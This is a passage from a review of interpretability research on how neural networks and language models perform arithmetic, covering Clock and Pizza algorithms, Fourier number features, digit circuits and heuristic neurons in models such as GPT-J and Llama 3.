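Yip and colleagues also found that the Clock formula explained 98% of the variation in their network's logits, compared with 86% for the Pizza formula. Most neurons responded strongly to one frequency and weakly to twice that frequency. The weaker signal pushes the output most strongly towards the correct answer when the operands are nearly opposite, where the Pizza method is weakest. Because it corrects for that weakness, the network's output looks like a Clock's even though the network computes its answer the Pizza way.

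### One algorithm or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They base this algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose we want a sum modulo 91, which is 7 × 13. If the answer leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, because no other number from 0 to 90 leaves both remainders.

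Neurons can produce such lists because their responses rise and fall in waves as the input number increases. With a modulus of 66, a neuron with frequency 11 repeats its response every 6 numbers, so it picks out numbers by their remainder after division by 6. With a modulus of 67, the response repeats about every 6.1 numbers, so the numbers it picks out are only approximately evenly spaced. McCracken and colleagues therefore call the algorithm an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. Several neurons share each frequency, each frequency narrows down the answer, and the logits are highest for numbers that the groups have in common.

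McCracken and colleagues' theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They found this pattern in Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain MLPs, over moduli that differed by several orders of magnitude. They could also replace the first-layer neurons with simple waves, usually without losing any accuracy. However, an MLP with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learns every possible frequency, and they do not know why adding either a layer or embeddings reduces the number so much.

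*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) similarly hypothesises that these networks all compute the same map from two circles to one and differ only in the intermediate steps. Whether there is one algorithm or two depends on how detailed the description is. Zhong and colleagues' tests clearly separate the Clock from the Pizza at the level of individual operations, but more abstractly, both resemble the partial rules that pick out 95 as the only number in the nineties that ends in 5. Unlike a loose collection of rules, the groups here follow one formula, which covers every sum in the table.

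Modular multiplication fits the same pattern. Earlier researchers had applied the methods used for addition to networks trained on multiplication, found a confusing mixture of all frequencies, and concluded that the algorithm was different. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the mixture came from those methods. Modulo 5, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 3 are the powers of 2 with exponents 0, 1, 2 and 3. To multiply 3 by 4, we can add their exponents, 3 and 2, to get 5. The exponents repeat every 4, so 5 is equivalent to 1, and 2 to the power 1 is 2, the remainder of 12 divided by 5. When the researchers analysed the network in terms of exponents, they found a few clean frequencies and neurons grouped by frequency, as in the Clock. A mechanism that looks like a disorderly table may therefore be orderly in different coordinates.

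### Ordinary addition, digit by digit

Ordinary sums don't wrap round, and a network that reads numbers as digits also has to carry. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers, with each digit as a separate token. The training data covered 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums, or fewer than one in 5,000, and the network learned to add with low loss on new sums, whose answers it could not have stored.

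The network, which writes the leading digit first, deals with each answer digit separately, using three attention heads that look at three neighbouring columns:

- One head adds the two digits in the column itself and ignores any carry. In 36+59, this gives 8 for the tens.
- Another looks at the next column to the right and distinguishes three cases: the digits produce a carry, they add up to exactly 9, or neither. Here 6+9 produces a carry, so the 8 becomes 9.
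- The last head checks whether the column after that produces a carry. This matters only when the middle column adds up to 9, because an incoming carry then passes straight through it.

When Quirke and Barez removed the head that adds the digits, the loss on sums without carries rose from 0.05 to 3.7. Removing either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08, as we would expect if those heads handle carries.

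The MLP then has to combine ten possible digit sums, three cases for the next column and two for the one after, which makes 60 combinations. Quirke and Barez propose that it has memorised the right digit for each, though they say they have not proved this by experiment. If they are right, the network follows a procedure that uses a small memorised table, as school addition does.

From this account, Quirke and Barez also predicted that the network would fail when a carry had to pass through two columns that each add up to 9. The network handles 45+55, where the carry from the units passes through one such column. In 445+555, the carry has to pass through two to produce the 1 in 1,000. The network uses digits from only two columns to the right, which leaves out the column where the carry starts, and its loss on such sums was high. There is no reason to expect a lookup table to fail on exactly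 these sums.

Other small networks split addition into different steps. *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) studied two-layer networks. The first layer mostly adds the digits in each column, attention in the second layer works out which columns receive a carry, and the final MLP adds it. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes how a network can handle long chains of carries. The network sorts columns by whether they will, won't or might produce a carry, then resolves the uncertain ones using the columns to their right.

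Maltoni and Ferrara, by contrast, saw no grokking and no visible stage of memorisation. They trained a small transformer on sums and products of binary numbers from 0 to 127, using three quarters of the 16,384 pairs. Accuracy on new pairs rose together with accuracy on the training pairs, and the network learned addition in under 50 epochs and multiplication in about 250. As a control, they replaced the sums with random answers, which a network can learn only by memorising. After 1,000 epochs it had learned 87.8% of them, so for this network learning to add was much easier than storing a table of the same size.

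Maltoni and Ferrara think that the network converts the digits into a representation of each number's size, computes with the sizes, and converts the result back into digits. In the middle layers, the distances between internal vectors followed numerical distance more closely than similarity between strings of digits. They also kept all pairs of numbers from 32 to 95 out of training, and accuracy on those pairs was 93.7%, compared with 100% when they held out the same number of pairs that looked alike as strings. They take the lower accuracy as a sign that the network interpolates between sizes it has seen. But holding out the numerical range also removed certain combinations of leading digits from training, which could confuse a network that works digit by digit. Both results are evidence against a lookup table, but it is less certain whether the network computes with sizes or digits.

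### Networks that saw only arithmetic

Researchers could tell whether these small networks used a table or an algorithm by looking inside them, and they observed one network changing from a table to an algorithm. But the networks were trained only on arithmetic. Nanda and colleagues' network was trained on the same set of about 3,800 sums 40,000 times, and the training constantly pushed its weights towards zero. A language model is trained on sums scattered through ordinary text, and it uses the same weights for everything else it does. *Omnigrok* (2022) also reports grokking on images of handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker and appeared only in a slightly unusual training setup.

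Nanda and colleagues also warn that their analysis took a great deal of manual work on a network with a single task, while larger models have many circuits. A language model also has to do ordinary addition, not modular addition, so it must give 95 for 36+59. A circle of period 10 gives only the last digit, 5. Even if large models use the Clock, as some researchers claimed in 2025, they still need a way to work out how large the answer is.

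## 2023 to 2024: locating arithmetic in pre-trained models and finding periodic number features

A pre-trained language model has dozens of layers and processes every position in the prompt, so researchers first had to find which parts matter for arithmetic. In 2023, Stolfo and colleagues used activation patching to locate them. They worked mainly with GPT-J and repeated their tests on three other open models: Pythia 2.8B, Meta's LLaMA 7B, and Goat, a version of LLaMA with extra training in arithmetic.

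### From the operands to the answer

The researchers asked GPT-J questions such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?", using six wordings for each of the four operations. Each prompt included two solved examples. All operands and answers were whole numbers from 1 to 300, each of which is a single token in GPT-J's vocabulary. The model answered 67.8% of the questions correctly.

For each test, they took two questions with the same operation, such as 36+59 and 25+7, and patched the output of one attention or MLP layer at one position from the first into the second. If the output helps to determine the answer, the swap should make 95 more probable and 32 less probable. They measured this as

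effect = ½ × [(P\*(95) − P(95)) / P(95) + (P(32) − P\*(32)) / P\*(32)]

where P is a probability without the swap and P\* is the probability with it.

Swaps had large effects in three places. One was the first MLP layer at the operands' positions, which was expected because the questions differed in their operands. The other two were at the last position, in attention layers 11 to 18 and the MLP layers around layer 20. Stolfo and colleagues concluded that attention carries information about the operands to the last position, where late MLP layers use it to produce the answer.

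Their control, which used pairs of problems with equal results, such as 25+7 and 14+18, supports this account. When the results differed, the MLP layers in the second half of the network accounted for 40.2% of the effect of all MLP layers, measured at the last position and on a logarithmic scale. When the results were equal, their share fell to 4.4%, while the effect of the attention layers hardly changed. The late MLP outputs therefore seem to carry the result, while the attention outputs seem to carry the operands. The late MLP layers' share fell similarly in the other three models.

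The late MLP layers also became more important as Pythia got better at questions with three operands. Before training on these questions, it answered 0.9% correctly, and the layers accounted for 13.5% of the effect. After training, it answered 39.7% correctly, and the layers' share rose to 24.7%.

Stolfo and colleagues treated each attention layer as a whole, but later studies looked at individual heads. *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) disabled the 1,024 heads in Llama-7B one at a time. Disabling a head lowered accuracy by 10 points or more in only three cases. In one of these, accuracy on two-digit addition fell from 96.8% to 42.9%. *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (2024) describes some heads that attend mainly to the operands and others that attend mainly to symbols or words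 for the operation, such as "+" or "plus". MLP layers then gradually produce the answer.

Stolfo and colleagues also compared arithmetic with the recall of facts. When GPT-J had to name the country whose capital is Paris, the late MLP layers at the last position accounted for only 4.2% of the effect. The main effect was in early layers, at the position of the word "Paris". For each task, they then identified the 400 most influential of the 4,096 outputs of MLP layer 19. The lists for arithmetic and for facts overlapped by 9% to 10%, about what would be expected by chance. The lists for sums written in digits and sums written in words overlapped by 50%.

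GPT-J therefore uses different components for arithmetic and for facts, but it could still be looking up sums. The model can retrieve a fact about Paris at the position of the name, because the fact depends on that one name. To get a sum, it first has to bring together two numbers from different positions. The late MLP layers could then either add the numbers or look up their sum.

### Adding with slow and fast waves

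Zhou and colleagues looked more closely at what the layers contribute to the answer. They had trained GPT-2-XL, a model with 48 layers, to add numbers from 0 to 260, so that no sum would exceed 520, the largest number that the model represents as one token. They used 27,400 questions for training, 3,420 for validation and 3,420 for testing. The total, 34,240, is close to 34,191, the number of possible pairs if 15+93 and 93+15 count as one, so the test questions were probably not just training questions with the operands reversed. The model answered 99.74% of the test questions correctly, making about nine errors.

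The researchers used the logit lens to read the model's best answer after each layer. Between layers 20 and 30, this answer was rarely the exact sum but was often within 10 of it. Later layers corrected it.

To see how the refinement works, they looked at the logits that each layer adds for every number from 0 to 520. When the question was 15+93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the logits of all even numbers, including the answer, 108. Attention in layer 40 raised the logits of numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by 5 and by 10. A Fourier transform can break such a list of logits into waves that repeat at regular intervals along the number line. The strongest high-frequency waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

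A simplified version shows how the waves single out 108. Suppose four waves of equal strength, with periods 520, 10, 5 and 2, all peak at 108. A wave with period T then gives the number n a score of cos(2π(n − 108)/T).

| Number | Period 520 | Period 10 | Period 5 | Period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 107 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −1.00 | 1.12 |
| 108 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 113 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
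| 118 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.99 |
| 208 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.35 |

The slow wave gives high scores to numbers of about the right size, but its scores for 107 and 108 are almost the same. The fast waves score those two very differently but give 108, 118 and 208 the same score. Only 108 scores highest on all four waves. In the real model the waves differ in strength, but Zhou and colleagues found that the five strongest were enough to give 108 the highest total.

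They also tested single waves on the whole test set. When they kept only the wave of period 2, the model's answer was correctly odd or even 99.59% of the time. When they kept only the wave of period 520, more than 96% of the answers were wrong, but they clustered around the right one. The slow waves therefore supply the rough size of the sum, which a circle of period 10 cannot give.

However, the waves describe what the layers contribute to the logits, not how the layers compute it. A layer that raises the logits of numbers ending in 8 might have added 5 and 3 by rotating around a circle or by using a stored rule for those digits. Researchers later proposed both kinds of mechanism, one in which models rotate a helix of number features and one in which neurons act as many small rules.

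### Removing the waves

The filter experiments by Zhou and colleagues showed that the model depends on both slow and fast waves. They counted waves with periods longer than about 10 as slow and the rest as fast. The full results also show how attention and the MLP layers each contribute to the computation. Without a filter, the model's accuracy was 99.7%.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLP layers | From both |
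|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Most of the estimate of the answer's size comes from the MLP layers. Accuracy collapses without their slow waves and hardly changes without those from attention. The fast waves are less clearly divided. Zhou and colleagues attribute them mainly to attention, but the MLP layers must also produce useful ones, which partly make up for the loss of those from attention. Removing the fast waves from the MLP layers alone lowers accuracy by less than two points, but removing them when they are already missing from attention lowers it by another 51.

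Attention has a larger role here than in GPT-J, where it seemed mainly to carry the operands. The two studies used different models and measurements, so they don't necessarily conflict. Stolfo and colleagues measured how much a swapped output changed the answer, while Zhou and colleagues examined which numbers each output made more likely.

### What pre-training contributes

The periodic features were already present in GPT-2-XL's embeddings, the vectors it assigns to tokens before the first layer. Its number embeddings varied strongly with periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and those of other pre-trained models had similar patterns.

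Zhou and colleagues then trained a network with the same design as GPT-2-XL from random weights, on the additions alone. It answered 94.44% of the test questions correctly but had no periodic features in its embeddings or its layers. All its errors were within 2 of the right answer, as we would expect from a network that estimates the size of a sum but lacks the high-frequency periodic features that determine the last digit.

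A similar test used GPT-2-small, which has 12 layers. Trained from random weights, it got 53.95% of the test questions right. With the pre-trained embeddings held fixed and everything else trained from random weights, it got 100% right and learned much faster. Repeating the comparison with five random starting points gave the same pattern each time. Pre-training had supplied representations of single numbers that made addition easier to learn.

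### Does a gradual answer rule out retrieval?

Zhou and colleagues treat the model's gradual progress toward the answer as evidence of calculation, because they expect retrieval to happen in a single step. They cite earlier research that found an MLP layer mapping a country directly to its capital.

But models can also recall memorised text gradually. In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) studied idioms such as "play it by ear", whose last word is hard to guess unless you have memorised the phrase. They collected 814 idioms, kept those that versions of GPT-2 and Google's BERT completed correctly, and tracked the last word's rank and probability at each layer. In GPT-2 large, the word rose towards the top of the ranking until layer 20 while its probability stayed below 10%, and then its probability increased sharply.

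According to *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), models retrieve known facts, too, by adding up the outputs of several mechanisms, none of which is sufficient alone. Addition differed from these cases in that GPT-2-XL's early answers were numerically close to the right one, but a lookup that blended the entries for similar sums would also start with numbers of about the right size.

The inference also fails in the other direction, because a single layer can determine a network's answer without the network having retrieved it. In the network that learned addition from scratch, the 40th MLP layer alone determined the answer, which is what Zhou and colleagues expected of retrieval. But the network got 94.44% of the test questions right, and their answers were not in its training data.

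Accuracy on unseen sums is therefore better evidence against a lookup table than gradual convergence is. The fine-tuned GPT-2-XL's pre-training data might have included some of the test sums, but this cannot explain the result for GPT-2-small, which took only its embeddings from pre-training. There is one embedding vector for each token, so the embeddings have no place to store the sum of a particular pair.

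These results rule out a lookup table of whole sums, but not a set of partial rules. The training questions covered 80% of the pairs, so nearly every test sum was very similar to some of the training sums. A network trained on 15+92 and 16+93 could have learned rules about size and last digits that also work for 15+93.

### Errors of 10 and digits on circles

In the simplified example, the best-fitting answers after 108 are 98 and 118, because they fit all the fast waves and fit the slow one only slightly worse. A model that adds this way should therefore be wrong by a multiple of 10 more often than by 1 or 2. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in several models that they had not trained on addition.

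| Model | Errors that were multiples of 10 |
|---|---|
| GPT-J | 93% |
| Phi-2 | 73% |
| PaLM-2 | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 100% |

If the errors had nothing to do with the last digit, only about 10% would be multiples of 10. Given four solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 also had waves with the same periods in their layers. The researchers could not look inside the other three models, so they offer Fourier features only as a hypothesis for those.

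Other mechanisms could produce the same errors. For example, a model that adds column by column and misses a carry from the units is also wrong by 10. The errors show that these models get the last digit right more reliably than the rest of the number, but not which mechanism is responsible.

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva looked at similar errors and proposed that models represent numbers digit by digit. They gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers and found that most wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. For 132+238+324+139, which makes 833, a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. If the model stored only a number's size, noise should usually produce an answer close to the right one.

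Comparing two numbers gave a similar result. When the numbers differed only in the units digit, Llama chose the wrong number as the larger in 6% of cases. When they differed only in the hundreds digit, it was wrong in 8%, although the numbers were much further apart.

From layer 3 onwards, Levy and Geva's circular probes for base-10 digits recovered whole numbers up to 2,000 with average accuracies of 91% in Llama and 92% in Mistral 7B. Mistral receives numbers one digit at a time and Llama does not, so the digit features do not depend on splitting numbers into digits in the input. Probes for digits in most other bases were no more than 20% accurate. A probe that placed the whole number on one large circle recovered it less than 1% of the time.

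To test whether Llama uses these circles, they gave it prompts such as "375+0=" and moved one digit halfway round its circle in layer 3. Moving the tens digit should change the answer from 375 to 325. Llama gave the exact intended answer in 10% of cases for the tens digit and 15% for the units and hundreds digits, compared with 0.1% for a random replacement. About half of the answers were close to the intended one. The circles affect the output, but the researchers had to amplify the altered signal by a factor of 19, and the exact change still usually failed. They suggest the model may have other representations of the number, or that some information had already moved elsewhere before layer 3.

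The circles for the units and tens digits closely resemble waves with periods of 10 and 100, because the units digit repeats every 10 numbers and the tens digit every 100. The exact value may still be present even though the single large circle failed. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) describes probes that read the logarithm of a number along a straight line, though Levy and Geva object that such probes follow the value closely but are too imprecise for exact arithmetic. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that a probe suited to wave-like patterns could read exact values from number embeddings with very high accuracy. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that wave-based probes also worked in the layers of six models from three families, with over 90% accuracy in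 most cases.

Levy and Geva also argue against memorised answers. Llama 3 8B gets about half of all sums of seven two-digit numbers right, and there are about 10¹⁴ such sums, far more than its training data could contain. The model therefore cannot be looking up whole problems in a memorised table, though it could still be combining smaller stored pieces.

Multiplication errors differ across models. Bolton and colleagues found that when the small model Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit of a product wrong, the digit it wrote still had the correct parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% by chance. They suggest that the model represents a digit's parity more robustly than the digit itself. Llama and Gemma models of similar size got the parity right only about as often as chance, but they made so many mistakes that they may have been close to guessing.

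### Why different models learn similar number features

Researchers noticed periodic number features in pre-trained models before the work on addition. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a feature that the tokens "2", "32" and "February" share, because each stands for a number that ends in 2. By 2026, researchers were asking why so many models learn such features.

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every pre-trained model they examined, including word vectors that predate large language models. They found the same periods in a count of how often each number occurs in text. People write round numbers more often, so a wave of period 10 may show only that the embeddings reflect how common each number is.

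They therefore applied a stricter test, which was whether a linear probe could sort numbers by their remainder, for example by their last digit. They proved that a wave of the right period is necessary for this but not sufficient. In the construction that they use for the proof, each number n has a position on a line. For last digits, the position is

position = A × (last digit of n) + B × (n/10, rounded down)

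With A = 5 and B = 0.03, 37 is at 35.09, 47 is at 35.12 and 38 is at 40.09. All numbers that end in 7 are close together, so a probe can easily separate them from the others. With B = 50, the same three numbers are at 185, 235 and 190, and numbers with different last digits alternate along the whole line. For the numbers from 0 to 999, no linear probe can identify the last digit more than 10.9% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The wave of period 10 is equally strong in both cases, because its strength depends only on A.

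The same thing happened in trained networks. Fu and colleagues trained several kinds of network on the same 10 billion tokens of web text and scored the probes on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect). Probes on the transformer scored 96 for telling odd numbers from even ones and 85 for identifying last digits. Probes on an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, scored close to 0, although the LSTM's period-10 wave was stronger than the transformer's.

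They conclude that waves alone are not reliable evidence that a model has learned remainders, and they cite the 2024 paper on addition, which shares several authors with theirs, as an example of that inference. The 2024 paper's main finding still holds. GPT-2-XL's embeddings scored at least 98 on the stricter test for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, and the filter experiments had shown that the model needed the waves to add correctly.

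Fu and colleagues changed the training data to find out what in the text produces these features. The waves persisted in every version, but the transformer's score for last digits changed. It fell from 85 to 29 when they moved the numbers into unrelated passages but kept their order, and to chance when they replaced every number with a random one, keeping each number as common as before. The score was 45 when the model's context included only one number at a time and 77 when it included up to eight.

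The useful features therefore come from the words and other numbers that appear near a number, and a model can learn them from text that contains no sums. This supports the possibility that models add frequent numbers more easily because they represent them more precisely. Fu and colleagues then trained two of these transformers on addition, and the one first trained on the original text learned faster than the one first trained on text with randomly replaced numbers.

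In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) give a related explanation for why months also form a circle in language models. How often two months appear together in text depends only on the time between them. They prove that this regularity produces a circle in models that learn word vectors from how often words appear together. The circle remains even when they remove every sentence that mentions two months together, because the use of other words also varies with the time of year.

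Networks can also learn periodic features from addition alone, depending on how numbers are split into tokens. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on nine-digit additions, with up to three digits in each token. To produce a token of the answer, the network has to add two operand tokens and any carry, then take the remainder after division by 1,000. Because 2, 5 and 10 divide 1,000, remainders after division by these numbers are useful for this, and the networks learned them almost perfectly. When every operand and answer fitted in one token, the networks never had to calculate a remainder, and their features varied with the random starting point and the training method. This may also explain why the version of GPT-2-XL that learned addition from scratch developed no periodic features, since all its numbers were single tokens.

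## October 2024: the claim that models use many small memorised rules

Zhou and colleagues had not shown how a model's layers make particular numbers more likely. In October 2024, Nikankin and colleagues proposed an explanation based on individual neurons. They concluded that language models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics, meaning many partial rules, and use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization".

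The researchers tested four open models without extra training. Each prompt had two whole numbers from 0 to 300, an operator and an equals sign, as in "226−68=". The prompts contained no solved examples, and every operand and answer was a single token. For division, only the whole part of the answer counted, so the correct answer to 45÷4 was 11. The table shows how often each model was right.

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
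|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

Half of the division questions had the answer 0, which helps explain why the two weaker models did best on division. GPT-J had done much better in the study by Stolfo and colleagues, which included solved examples in its prompts.

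### From the circuit to 200 neurons per layer

Nikankin and colleagues looked for the circuit using 100 questions per operator, all of which the model answered correctly, and kept another 100 for testing. They patched one component at a time and found that information flowed much as Stolfo and colleagues had described. In Llama 3 8B, the first MLP layer adds numerical features to each operand. For example, one of its neurons fires for numbers above 100, and another for numbers that end in 8. Three attention heads then each copy one token to the equals sign: the first operand, the operator or the second operand. The MLP layers from layer 16 onwards produce the answer. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, but multiplication needed 20.

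The researchers then replaced the output of every component outside the circuit with its average and calculated

faithfulness = (S(circuit) − S(nothing)) / (S(full model) − S(nothing))

where S is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. S(nothing) is the value when averages replace every component. S(full model) is always 1, because the model had answered all these questions correctly. Averaged over the four operators, the circuit's faithfulness was 0.96.

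The circuit alone may not get 96% of the questions right, because S can be high even when the circuit's answer is wrong. For example, if the circuit gives the correct answer a logit of 19 and a wrong answer a logit of 20, S is 0.95.

A circuit with high faithfulness can also contain more than one mechanism. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and looked for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B that covered both. The circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. Circuits they found for one task alone scored 0.12 or less on the other, so the joint circuit combined two mechanisms. A circuit for addition could likewise combine several ways of adding.

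Nikankin and colleagues next patched individual neurons in the later MLP layers and ranked them by their effect on the answer. Faithfulness stayed high when they kept only the top 200 neurons in each layer, about 1.5% of that layer, and set the rest to their average values. About 45% of the important neurons for each operator were unique to that operator, so they analysed each operator separately, using 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, or 3,200 per operator.

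### What the neurons respond to

By looking at when these neurons fired, the researchers identified several types of heuristic.

| Type | The neuron fires when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies in an interval | Result between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | An operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | Result divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | An operand or the result has certain digits in certain places | Operand with 1 in the hundreds and 2 in the units |
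| Identical operands | The two operands are equal | In subtraction, raises the logit of 0 |
| Several results | The answer to a division is one of two to four numbers | 4, 5 or 7 |

Some of the neurons respond to both operands and raise the logits of matching answers, which Nikankin and colleagues call direct heuristics. Indirect heuristics depend on one operand and often provide features for later layers instead of favouring plausible answers. For example, one neuron in layer 16 fires for additions with a small first operand, but the numbers whose logits it raises most include 922, 169 and 41.

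To label thousands of neurons, the researchers automated the comparison between neurons and rules. For the rule "result between 150 and 180", they first listed all 4,216 subtractions that fit it, using operands up to 300. They then listed the 4,216 subtractions for which the neuron scored highest. For an indirect heuristic, the score was the neuron's activation. For a direct one, they multiplied the activation by the logit that the neuron's output vector gives to the correct answer. If the two lists shared at least 60% of their subtractions, the neuron got the label. They chose this threshold by estimating, from manual checks, how many false matches and missed matches different thresholds would produce.

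A neuron could have several labels. One addition neuron matched two result ranges, 240 to 270 and 250 to 300, as well as a digit pattern with a 5 in the tens place. The procedure labelled 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator, and the researchers saw no clear pattern in the rest.

### Working out 226−68 from three rules

A simplified example shows how rules like these can combine to single out an answer. Given 226−68, the Llama neuron for results between 150 and 180 favours numbers in that range. Suppose a second neuron favours results ending in 8, and a third favours results between 130 and 160. These two neurons are hypothetical, but Nikankin and colleagues found rules of both types. Of the numbers from 150 to 180, only 158, 168 and 178 end in 8, and only 158 is also between 130 and 160.

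The model doesn't eliminate candidates one by one, because the neurons add to the logits independently. If each neuron adds one point to every number that fits its rule, the totals are:

| Number | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Between 130 and 160 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 88 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

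The correct answer gets the highest score, although every rule also raises the scores of many wrong answers. In the real model, neurons differ in strength and many more of them contribute.

### Removing the rules

If the model answers this way, removing a rule should mainly affect the questions it applies to. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by setting all the neurons with a given label to zero. For each label, they compared 100 questions that fitted the rule with 100 that did not, all of which Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on the questions that fitted the rule, and by less on the others.

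The researchers give two reasons why the model still got most of the affected questions right. First, some neurons do not fire for every question their rule should cover, so removing them does not affect the questions they miss. Second, other rules support the same answer. In the simplified example, removing "ends in 8" would leave the eleven numbers from 150 to 160 tied. But a real model may also have neurons for even results and for results that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, which together favour numbers ending in 8.

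In another experiment, the researchers chose which neurons to remove separately for each question. For 226−68, for example, they identified the rules that fit the operands and the correct answer, then zeroed the neurons that best matched those rules. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of randomly chosen neurons whose rules did not fit the question. This happened in all four models, and the effect was larger in the two Llama models.

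This experiment shows that the labels predict which neurons matter for which question, but it is weaker evidence that the neurons act as independent rules. The matching procedure gives direct heuristics high scores for supporting correct answers, so when the answer was 158, the researchers were removing neurons that favour 158. Removing them would also hurt performance in a network that used the Clock, if different neurons responded most strongly at different points on the circle.

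### What happens when the model is wrong

Nikankin and colleagues considered two ways in which a bag of heuristics could fail. Too few rules might apply to a question, or the rules that apply might give the correct answer too little support. They compared 50 questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The questions it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, which counts against a shortage of rules. But together those neurons contributed slightly less to the correct answer's logit than on the questions it got right, so weak support seems the better explanation.

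The difference was small, and it does not explain why the model gives a particular wrong answer. To explain that, researchers would have to show that the same neurons support the wrong number more than the right one. The circuit's faithfulness of 0.96 doesn't help explain errors, because it was measured only on questions the model answered correctly.

Circuits can match a model's correct answers very well and still miss most of its errors. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested this on a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Circuits from four methods gave the same answer as the model in 97.3% to 99.5% of cases where the model was right, but in only 11.4% to 41.7% of cases where the model was wrong. When they restored some attention heads that one circuit had left out, the share of the model's errors that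 it reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 points.

The same check is harder to run on arithmetic because good models make few mistakes. Zhang and colleagues had only 56 errors from 1,000 subtractions by Llama 3.1 8B, and they left out addition because the test questions produced just seven. But the finding on names suggests that the 3,200 neurons could be enough to explain Llama's correct answers but only partly explain its mistakes.

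### Whether an earlier mechanism came first

The small networks that grokked modular addition memorised their training sums before they learned an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues examined saved versions of Pythia 6.9B, from step 23,000 of training to the final step, 143,000, to see whether the heuristics had also replaced an earlier method.

The neurons that had a heuristic label at the end of training acquired it gradually. At each earlier stage, these neurons already accounted for an average of 79% of all heuristic neurons' contribution to performance. The researchers also repeated the experiment in which they chose neurons for each question. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, much lower than removing random heuristic neurons did. The researchers saw no sign that the heuristics had replaced another mechanism.

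However, step 23,000 was the earliest version that did arithmetic well enough to study, so the model could have relied on memorised sums before then. Pythia is also a poor test case, because even at the end of training it got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, and the researchers tested the effect of removing neurons only on questions it had answered correctly. Its development may not be typical of models that learn to add reliably, such as Llama 3 8B.

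### Symbols, words and code

If a model has stored rules for arithmetic, it should be able to use them however a question is phrased. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three small Llama models the same problems in symbols, as Python code and as word problems, and found that the format made a large difference to accuracy. Llama 3 8B got 96.9% of a set of multiplications right in code, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% as word problems.

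They ranked the neurons in the later MLP layers separately for each format and looked for those that appeared in all three rankings. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer. Removing the shared neurons quickly reduced the support for the correct answer, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

Naganna and colleagues then took problems that a model solved when they were written in code or words but got wrong when they were written in symbols. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the mistakes in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication, while copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the model mostly uses the same circuit for the different formats and that failures come from differences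 in how strongly its neurons fire.

This conclusion may be too strong. The two runs had the same operands, so by the later layers the successful run already contained the correct answer, and copying the neurons may just have transferred it. The experiment is good evidence that the formats share neurons that carry the answer or turn it into a token, but it doesn't show that the model computes the answer the same way in each format.

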